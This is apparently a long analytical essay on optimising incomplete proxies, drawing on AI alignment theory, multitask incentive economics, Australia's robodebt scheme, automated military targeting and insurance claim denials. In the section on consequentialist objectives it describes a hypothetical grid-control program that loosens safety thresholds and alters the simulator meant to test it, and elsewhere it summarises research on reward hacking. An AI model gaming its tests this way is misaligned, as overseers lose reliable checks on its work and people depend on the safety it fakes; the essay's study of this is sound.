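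### Early gains and later losses

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Because the values are squared, raising an attribute by one uses up more of the 100 the higher the attribute already is. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer puts only A and B in the proxy.

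Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with a simple chronological feed that scores low on revenue and engagement but high on diversity and well-being. If the machine raises A and B together, the values change like this:

| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| Highest utility | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
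| Utility back where it started | 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| End, with no floor above 0 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| End, with floors of 4 on C and D | 5.83 | 4.00 | 11.66 | 19.66 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough attention to gain about 3.4 times as much revenue, so the trade is well worth making. When all four attributes reach 5, each point taken from diversity or well-being adds one point to the proxy. After that, each point adds less than one, but the machine continues because the proxy is still rising. The last 0.58 added to the proxy lowers utility by 3.42.

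If a company tested this system for a few months and surveyed its users honestly, it would find that the proxy and the users' overall benefit had both risen, and it could correctly conclude that the target had worked so far. But a successful trial is weak evidence about what the same target will do once the company optimises it harder, because losses can follow early gains. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations, utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

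A floor of 4 on diversity and well-being changes the result a great deal. Utility ends at 19.66, close to the best possible value. The floor does not have to be exact, since any level between 2 and 6.78 leaves people better off than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But in this example, a floor of 6.78, which would protect diversity and well-being completely, would prevent any gain, because revenue and engagement can grow only by taking attention from them.

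Somebody also has to notice when an attribute reaches its floor, and the designer may have left well-being out because it was hard to measure. It is probably easier to tell that a community is in serious trouble than to score its well-being from 0 to 10, so a floor still needs some measurement, but less than a complete objective does.

### When the loss has no limit

In this example, the missing attribute's lower bound of 0 limits the damage. In Theorem 2, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take utility below that level if the missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when the problem meets a mathematical condition called compactness, which loosely means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition,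 given some technical assumptions.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Among all the states that give people at least the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy value. If the missing attribute can still fall in that state, the machine can lower it slightly and raise the proxy above that value. The resulting state must therefore give people less than the chosen level of utility.

Suppose people lose one point of welfare for each unit of attention taken from community well-being. The first unit also produces extra revenue worth two points, the next one point, the next half a point, and so on. Revenue rises at every step, but its total contribution never reaches four points. Overall, people are one point better off after the first unit, slightly worse off after four, about 6 points worse off after ten, and about 96 points worse off after a hundred.

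Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their recommendation example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its formula does not quite fit. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the system would stop at 14.14 even without a lower bound. Few real losses are unlimited anyway. In practice, Theorem 2 matters because the harm depends on how far something can fall before someone or something stops it.

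The early gains are not guaranteed either. Nothing in the model limits how much the machine destroys of what the proxy omits, so it might eliminate a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who has to prepare for this worst case can do no better than switch the machine off immediately. The figures in the table assume that the machine destroys no more than it needs to for each gain in revenue.

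### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had studied a similar problem in people about thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. A teacher can do this without cheating, because her effort is limited and the school pays extra for putting it into test scores.

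In their model the teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus that depends on the test. If she is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured performance is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking, and d is the amount of effort she withdraws from thinking for each unit she adds to basic skills. (In Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation d is C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from how the two kinds of effort affect her personal costs.) Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 20. If the tasks do not compete, the bonus should be 10. If each extra unit on basic skills displaces a quarter of a unit of thinking, it should be 5, and if it displaces half a unit, the school should pay no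 bonus at all. When the teacher dislikes risk, errors in the test reduce the best bonus further.

Their result about a builder renovating a house is more extreme. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without any such care, and that the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. They also assume that he does not mind how he divides those hours, so he divides them as the homeowner asks. But if she adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour he spends on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, and he gives up care altogether. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Real builders are less single-minded, so a small bonus would probably do less harm.

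Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast food that fits the theory. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, so they had a strong incentive to sell more, but they lost money if they let the business run down. Managers of company-owned restaurants, who did not bear that loss, typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Chains could have other reasons to pay these managers a plain salary, so this is only modest support for the theory.

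An employer can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two workers, it is best to give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A benefits agency gains little by having one official send out debt notices as fast as possible while another holds the hearings that should come first.

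### Why weak incentives do not restrain an optimiser

A fixed salary works in these models because people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy working up to a point, and that teachers put some effort into higher-order thinking even when nobody rewards it. Reducing the bonus gives a teacher room to do what she already cares about. The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no motive outside its objective, so shrinking its reward doesn't have this effect. Their Theorem 1 holds for any proxy that rises with its attributes, so a designer who divides every score by 100 gets exactly the same final state.

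*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with a person doing the same job, using an example from earlier AI safety research. The robot receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. A person whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around the vase. She may have to pay for it if she breaks it, she could lose her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute her behaviour to the laws and customs that fill the gaps in any contract, so it does not require unusual kindness.

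They do think that Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice can apply to machines. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but have only unreliable ways to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They may then have to weaken the reward for speed for the reward for cooperation to have much effect. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the car's objective includes some reward for cooperation, even if it is unreliable. Without one, weakening the reward for speed would accomplish nothing.

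An AI system may also fall between the worker and the pure optimiser. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this with a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how far the system's behaviour follows its evaluation instead of the designer's actual goals. If the designer gives a quality weight w and the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the system behaves as if the quality's weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation does not cover the quality, r is 0 and the weight is only (1 − λ)w. The system has limited computing effort to divide among qualities, so it gives uncovered ones less than the designer would want.

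The size of this shortfall depends heavily on λ. If two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation covers only one of them, r equals w, and quality grows with the square root of effort, then the ideal division of effort is 50:50. With λ at one half, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality, but with λ at one tenth, it puts in only 55%. Wang and Huang are right that the distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, but a distortion of five percentage points could be quite acceptable. Their proof compares the system with an ideal one, so it does not establish that the evaluation leaves people worse off than they would be without it.

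They expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. A company that moved from 10 tools to 100 and increased its evaluation budget tenfold would cover about a ninth of the share it covered before. This calculation counts every interaction equally, but if the company checked the most dangerous ones first, its protection would fall much less than its coverage.

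### When a target rewards the means

Organisations often choose a target that is a means to what they want, such as the number of homes near a bus stop, and this can do the same kind of damage as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly even a small reward for a means can turn out. In its example, a machine moves between an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The machine can reach the goal only from the preparatory state, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state for a long time.

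Suppose the goal is worth 100, each period of preparation loses 1, and the machine spends an average of 50 periods in the ordinary state before it can prepare again. If it always moves on from preparation when it can, it earns 99 every 52 periods, or about 1.9 a period. Now suppose the designer, who knows that preparation is useful, replaces the loss with a reward of 5. Always moving on then scores about 2.0 a period, but staying in preparation forever scores 5 a period. The machine will stay, and its true result is a loss of 1 in every period, which is the worst possible.

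An employment agency might create a similar problem by giving its advisers a little credit for every week a jobseeker spends on a training course. The effect occurs only when the goal is rarely available and the means can continue indefinitely, as when jobs are scarce and courses are easy to repeat. The three researchers prove the result only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work.

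### Knowing when to stop

In the recommendation example, utility is highest when the proxy reaches 10, but designers could not tell from the revenue and engagement figures when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising smoothly past that point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate such a point in advance. Designers cannot state exactly what people want, and training does not produce a system that perfectly follows even the objective they do state. For example, a program that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may partly learn to recognise leaves.

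Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation by general-purpose AI needs a limit set in advance. This is an argument for caution under uncertainty. They call it plausible that strong optimisation makes things steadily worse by default, but not knowing where the peak is does not show that a particular system is near it. A limit can also stop optimisation too early. If the website's managers stopped when the proxy reached 5, they would get only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

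Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine targets that score only outcomes, not how the machine achieves them. Their baseline is a machine that knows nothing about its surroundings or people's preferences, and so is useless but mostly harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable machine with a fixed target will do worse than this baseline unless the target contains an enormous amount of information about what people value. The designer would have to specify many safe outcomes, because any one of them will probably turn out to be unattainable. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

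One of their hypothetical cases is a program that runs an electricity grid and must keep outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The program reduces the count by loosening the thresholds, then alters the simulator meant to test its work. An incompetent program could not do this, because its changes would be rejected. The example involves gaming as well as omission, since the program interferes with the test.

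The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. If the designer limits how strongly the machine optimises, even a target with very little information can produce better results than the baseline. Designers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a system's behaviour close to that of an earlier version. But the theorem proves only that a suitable target and amount of optimisation exist, and gives no method for finding them in practice.

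The pessimistic result depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. A machine that learned that a blackout in one city was terrible would have learned nothing about how bad a blackout in another city would be. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the information needed would probably still be prohibitive. They prove their theorems only for a target that the designer fixes in advance, and suggest that revising it over time might avoid the problem.

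### When omitted considerations survive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a proxy may be correlated with a goal and still be a bad thing to maximise. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse. The effect depends on the measure, the options available and the setting.

Some considerations left out of the target improve along with it. Economists call two tasks complementary when effort on one reduces the marginal cost of effort on the other, the standard definition given in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, d is then negative, and the bonus for the measured task should be larger than if the tasks were independent. A hospital that minimises its costs has a similar reason to keep its wards clean, because infections are expensive. Theorem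 1 does not apply to cleanliness here, since cleaning less would cost money instead of freeing it. But minimising costs protects cleanliness only where it saves money, so it gives the hospital no reason to change a dying patient's sheets for her comfort.

When goals overlap, choosing one as the target can also sacrifice less of the other than it seems. The health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could allocate its limited places by cost or by illness, but selecting patients by illness still picked out many of the expensive ones.

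Optimisation is also more defensible when the existing arrangement wastes a lot. Suppose the recommendation system had started with revenue and engagement at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 4 each. It would have been using 40 of the 100 available units, with a utility of 12. The machine could raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each without reducing the other two, which would bring utility to 19.66. Even if it continued until diversity and well-being were at 0, utility would be 14.14, still higher than at the start. A defender of automation can fairly say that many public services resemble this starting point more than the efficient one in the table. But the people who depended on diversity and well-being would still have lost them, and total utility does not show whether anyone compensated them.

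Finally, some considerations that the target leaves out don't compete with it for resources. A benefits agency that optimises the money it recovers has no reason to be rude to a claimant, because politeness takes no extra time or money. But reading her payslips or listening to her explanation takes an official's time, and saving that time is often the reason for automating the decision.

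## How people and pauses that slow the output are removed

When an organisation targets output per hour, it can see at once how much a delay reduces output, but it may never see the delay's benefit. Suppose two officials at a benefits agency review suspected overpayments. One phones each claimant before she decides, and closes 20 files a week. The other decides from the file alone and closes 60. Even if the phone calls prevent five false debts a week, the agency's weekly report shows only that the first official closes a third as many files. Claimants who never receive a false debt have no reason to write in, and those whom the second official wrongly bills will complain months later, probably to a different department.

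The report measures every delay in days, whether a file was sitting in a tray, an official was making a phone call, or two officials were arguing about a hard case. A manager who reads it will want the phone calls to stop. She would be right to cut some delays, since leaving a file in a tray for three weeks does not improve the decision. But to tell which delays are useful, she would have to ask what people were doing in the meantime, and that also takes time.

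### Separating conception from execution

The American writer Harry Braverman thought that managers take decisions away from their staff to gain control as well as speed. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he examined the ideas of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who promoted "scientific management" around the start of the twentieth century. Taylor wanted managers to collect what skilled workers knew, work out the best method in a planning office, and give each worker written instructions. A machinist who used to decide how to cut a piece of metal would instead follow an instruction card. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It lets the employer hire people at lower wages. It also gives the employer control, because a worker who doesn't know the reason for a method can't easily object to it.

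The official who phones claimants decides what would prove a debt and then finds out whether that proof exists. Suppose a planning team decides once, for every case, that a mismatch between two records is proof enough. The official then only has to send the letter, which a computer can do more cheaply. The important change is the team's decision, which comes before anyone buys the computer.

Later sociologists objected that Braverman made managers look more powerful and consistent than they are, and that new technology sometimes gives workers more skilled jobs. The separation can also protect people. A nurse who follows a dosing chart is carrying out somebody else's plan, and her patients are safer than if she worked out every dose herself. But she can stop and phone the doctor if a dose looks wrong, and the separation becomes much more dangerous when she loses the authority to do that.

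### Discretion that nobody records

Managers may also remove judgement without realising it was there. Kevin T. Baker, a historian of computing, argues this in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay about military targeting. No written procedure covers every case, so somebody has to interpret the rules, notice exceptions and recognise when the categories no longer fit. But an organisation gets much of its authority from appearing to follow rules. If its leaders admitted the result depends on which official handles the file, people would ask why they should accept it. Staff therefore use their judgement and describe it as following the procedure.

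Baker describes a "bureaucratic double bind" in which an organisation can't function without judgement but can't acknowledge it. He draws on Porter's point that numbers are easier to defend than judgements. Since nobody records the interpretive work, anyone who automates the written procedure will leave it out, and may mistake the time it took for waste.

Trade unions have long taken advantage of the gap between procedures and practice. When staff "work to rule", they do exactly what the rulebook requires, and the service often becomes much slower. This is decent evidence that written procedures are incomplete. Baker's claim that organisations have to hide their discretion is less certain, because courts and hospitals grant it openly and keep their authority. It also matters whether managers knew about the check that was removed. If they didn't, someone can fix the problem by telling them,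 but the managers in Australia did know.

### How robodebt moved the work of checking

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, had legal powers to obtain documents and question officials. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to require the employer to provide exact payment details if the recipient couldn't help them explain an income mismatch. Under robodebt, the Department of Human Services treated the income on the tax record as correct unless the recipient disproved it.

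The department planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as staff had done before. The government expected the package of measures that included robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of nearly all of them. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff used to review in a year.

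The department had moved the work of finding out what each person had earned to the recipients, who might have to account for their earnings as far back as five years. When the scheme started, the department's website told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. If each of the 20,000 people contacted in a week spent five hours looking for records, they did 100,000 hours of unpaid work that the department did not count against its savings, about as much as 2,600 full-time employees do in a week.

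The false debt of the casual worker who earned A$26,000 in half a year depended on the period her employer had declared to the tax office, because the computer spread her income evenly over that period. If the employer gave the exact dates, the computer divided the total by the 13 fortnights she had worked, got A$2,000 for each, and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year, and the computer then divided by 26 and got a misleading A$1,000. Nobody checked the dates, although a phone call to the employer would have settled them.

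Even recipients who responded could have their income averaged. Some logged in and confirmed the figure on the screen because it was their correct income for the year. The department had not warned them that it would use their answer to calculate an average. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. But social security law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that support would reach people when they had little or no income.

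According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, staff began running a manual version in July 2015, a year before the online system went live. When a recipient did not reply, they relied on averages from the tax record, as the online system later did, and the department's use of averaging increased dramatically. After heavy public criticism in early 2017, the responsible minister put a manual step back into the procedure before any debt was calculated from an average. He left the averaging in place, and recipients still had to prove that they owed nothing. In both versions officers were involved but no longer had to find out whether the debt existed, so counting the humans "in the loop" would not have shown that this check was missing.

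### The warnings

The department had other ways of catching the error, but its officials bypassed each one. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% were different, which means the method almost never gave the right amount. The people with incorrect debts may still have owed money, since an averaged debt can be too large or too small.

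In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. When the department repeated its objections in January 2015, officials at Human Services removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the brief to the minister. The brief still mentioned that the law would have to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income and calculating overpayments would stay the same.

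Later warnings came from people closer to the results:

- In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.
- Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, who, the inquiry found, failed to engage with her concerns.
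- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears complaints about government decisions, repeatedly ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases and carried on as before. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not use them.
- An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that the averaging was not permissible. Officials left the advice in draft and did nothing about it.

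The social policy professor Peter Whiteford also gave a warning in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that the method could not establish a debt without further evidence.

Some officials noticed the legal objection and deleted it, which does not fit the theory that they were too absorbed in the target to notice objections. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. It called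 both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal trial. It found that the other four people referred by the Royal Commission had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

The target still helps explain why officials behaved this way. Only averaging could produce the promised savings, so a lawyer who questioned it threatened the whole amount. The Royal Commission described intense pressure to "just get it done". It also gave an explanation that has little to do with efficiency. Ministers had spent years presenting people on benefits as a burden and a likely source of fraud, although the evidence showed that fraud was minuscule. A government that respected recipients more might have automated the same comparison but still presumed that they had told the truth. We therefore can't tell from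 Robodebt how much of the harm came from pursuing savings and how much from contempt for recipients.

The scheme missed its own target. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. The department had also overestimated the number of debts and their average size. The inquiry could not establish how many debts cost more to recover than they were worth. In June 2026 the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 people. Beach approved A$475 million in compensation, in addition to a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

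According to The New Daily (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new compensation, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money that nobody owed.

### The military's case for speed

Armies have a better reason to hurry than benefits agencies do. A rocket launcher may fire and move within minutes, and soldiers who call for help under attack can't wait for a committee to decide. In 2014 the US defence secretary and his deputy, Robert Work, announced a strategy to offset the weapons that China and Russia had acquired. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, Work said the strategy was meant to let American forces make decisions faster than their opponents.

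Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, was supposed to improve judgement as well as speed. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw it, said thousands of intelligence analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. A single drone mission could produce hundreds of hours of video, more than anyone had time to watch. If software watched it, analysts would have more time to think. This is a good argument for automation, and it would also apply to the benefits official if a computer filled in her forms so that she had time to make phone calls.

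Work also argued that automation could save lives. Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, quotes a 2021 talk in which he said that misidentified targets are the biggest cause of accidental attacks. He suggested that artificial intelligence might identify targets better than tired or frightened people do, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", though he acknowledged that no one had yet proved it. Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, replies that claims of precision confuse hitting a target accurately with identifying it correctly. A missile can accurately hit a building that was put on the target list by mistake. She adds that software trained on people's labels will repeat the assumptions behind them. Her first objection works against anyone who cites missile accuracy as proof of correct identification. But Work's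 hypothesis was about identification itself, so only a comparison of error rates between people and software could settle it.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Google gave up the original Maven contract in 2018 after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. The data company Palantir took over and built what became the Maven Smart System. Baker pieced together how it works from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, though he says a civilian can know only so much about it. Operators used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Maven brings these together on one screen. With three clicks, an operator turns a point on a map into a formal detection, which then moves across a board from one stage of the procedure to the next. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, an officer chooses from the ranking, and the target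 goes to another officer for approval or, in some units, straight to execution.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven in exercises that began in 2020. Roughly 2,000 people worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume of work in the exercises. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people divide these decisions equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

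These figures measure only output. Baker gives no error rate for either the 2,000 people or the 20, and the figures come from an exercise, not a war. Some of the decisions are presumably to reject a target, which may take very little time. Much of the saving could also come from operators no longer having to copy coordinates between systems, which slowed them down and introduced mistakes. The figures do show that the Army chose the number of decisions and the number of people as measures of success. By those measures, an officer who spends an hour doubting one target reduces the team's output by 50 decisions.

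An automated process can keep human review even when the reviewers check very little. Suchman cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to known militants and marked about 37,000 of them as possible targets. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that the person was male. If the account is accurate, a person approved every target but checked only the target's sex.

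### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Baker puts the dead at between 175 and 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. He says that American forces carried out the strike and that Maven processed the target list. By his account, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the school as a military facility, and nobody had updated the record since at least 2013, although a wall separated the school from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

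The public evidence for this account is uneven. Baker cites no official finding on how the school became a target, and his footnote for the claim that the record was outdated refers to a 2018 newspaper article about Google's employees, which cannot support it. He quotes a former senior defence official, who told the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that the building had been on a target list for years and that "this was missed". The official's statement supports the idea of an old error, but it comes from one unnamed person. The headline of an Al Jazeera investigation published on 3 March, when the United States and Israel were both denying involvement, called the targeting likely "deliberate". If so, the strike did not result from a failure to check the target.

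The school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, so anyone who searched for it would have found it. Baker argues that nobody searched because decisions were being made at a rate of 1,000 an hour. He also thinks the public argument over whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the target distracted people from this. The parts of Maven that detect and track targets are older image-recognition and sensor software, and people who could be held accountable decided to speed up the procedure.

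Speed is a weaker explanation than it first appears. By Baker's own count, American forces struck 6,000 targets in three weeks, or about 12 an hour. At that pace, 20 people on duty around the clock would have had over an hour and a half of combined working time per target. In a panel discussion reproduced in Boston Review's *Artificial Reason*, Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on automated warfare, gave a much faster pace of one American or Israeli strike every 77 seconds. Even then, a team of 20 would have had about 25 minutes of combined working time per strike. These averages don't account for the rush of the first morning or the targets that officers considered and dropped. But if the building had been on a list for years, there was plenty of time to look it up before the war began.

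A more convincing version of the argument is that nobody had the job of checking. Baker cites useful evidence from Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who later studied targeting. Lindsay found that military organisations had more procedures for building a case against a target than for inspecting that case. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American planners had a street address for a Yugoslav government office but no coordinates, so they estimated its location from three outdated maps. The strike hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the office, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved there, but the military's database did not include the move. Reviewers approved the target several times, each relying on the previous review.

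On the night of that strike, an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. Someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, the military term for unintended harm to civilians. He couldn't put his concern in those terms, so the strike went ahead. His doubt was unmeasured, and the procedure allowed for it only if it fitted an existing category. This happened nearly 20 years before Maven, with many people involved, so restoring the 2,000 staff of 2003 would not be enough. Their record was also poor. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in that invasion, and none killed the intended person.

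### British and American shifts in 2003

One study of the same invasion seems to show that pausing did some good. John Fyfe, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, examined how the air operations centre handled time-sensitive targets, which forces must strike quickly or lose. British officers held key leadership positions on some of the shifts. Artificial Bureaucracy quotes Fyfe's view that their "more reserved, conservative personalities" had "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. The British stopped to reconsider the risks and benefits before approving a strike, while American leaders pressed ahead. The shifts under British leadership had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

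Baker concludes that what later reformers measured as delay was the mechanism that caught mistakes. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't establish this, because the shifts differed in more than temperament. The British worked under more restrictive rules of engagement, which may have prevented them from approving the most dangerous strikes however quickly they worked. Nobody assigned targets to shifts at random. Serious incidents are also rare, so the absence of any on British shifts may be luck. If there had been four incidents and the British had led half the shifts, chance alone would have put all four on American shifts one time in 16.

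A fair test would count incidents per approved strike and also the harm caused by caution, such as people later killed by targets who escaped. Baker reports neither figure. Fyfe observes that British officers, who had the authority to refuse and rules that gave them a reason to, stopped operations from moving too fast on numerous occasions. This is probably more useful than the totals because it describes how the pause worked in practice.

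### Automated review of health insurance claims

American health insurers have good reason to review treatment, because some care is useless or fraudulent and paying for it leaves less money for everyone else. Insurers generally need a doctor or other clinician to refuse a claim on medical grounds, so they can't remove the reviewer, but they can reduce the time the reviewer spends.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match the treatment on an approved list, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and could not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment.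 Patients could still have to pay the bill, and some sued the company in California later in 2023.

Other cases involve care that patients have not yet received. In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for people over 65. They found that UnitedHealthcare, its largest insurer, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing is a reason to suspect automation, but the rates alone don't show that it caused the increase, or how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

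In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient should need care, and cut off payment on that basis even when the patient's doctors disagreed. They said that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that very few patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps to plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue their claim that the company had broken its contract, which promised decisions by clinical staff. The 90% figure is an allegation, and even if it were exact, it would not be the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

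The government has since brought a similar procedure into traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for very few services. A pilot called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, began in six states in January 2026 and was planned to run for six years. Technology companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The companies receive a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, but a doctor also signed each of Cigna's refusals.

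## What happens to the moral judgement of the people who remain

If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors at Cigna could still have approved any claim that the computer flagged, but they had little chance to find a reason to do so in 1.2 seconds. Automation can weaken the moral judgement of people in their position in three ways. They may have no occasion to judge, because each case reaches them already decided. They may lose their skill at judging because they rarely do it. And they may stop feeling responsible for the result because each person carries out only one step.

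An insurer could give its doctors the chance to use their judgement again in a day, by giving each of them the patient's file and half an hour to read it. This would not help much if the doctors no longer knew what to look for, or if they thought the decision was really the computer's.

### Judgement and reckoning

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished two abilities that people often confuse. "Reckoning" is calculation, including the sophisticated kind that lets a computer recognise a face. "Judgement" is deliberation by someone who cares whether her beliefs are true of the world and takes responsibility for acting well in it. A computer can compare a claimant's two income records perfectly without caring whether she really received the money. Smith thought existing AI systems could only reckon, though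 he did not rule out machines that judge.

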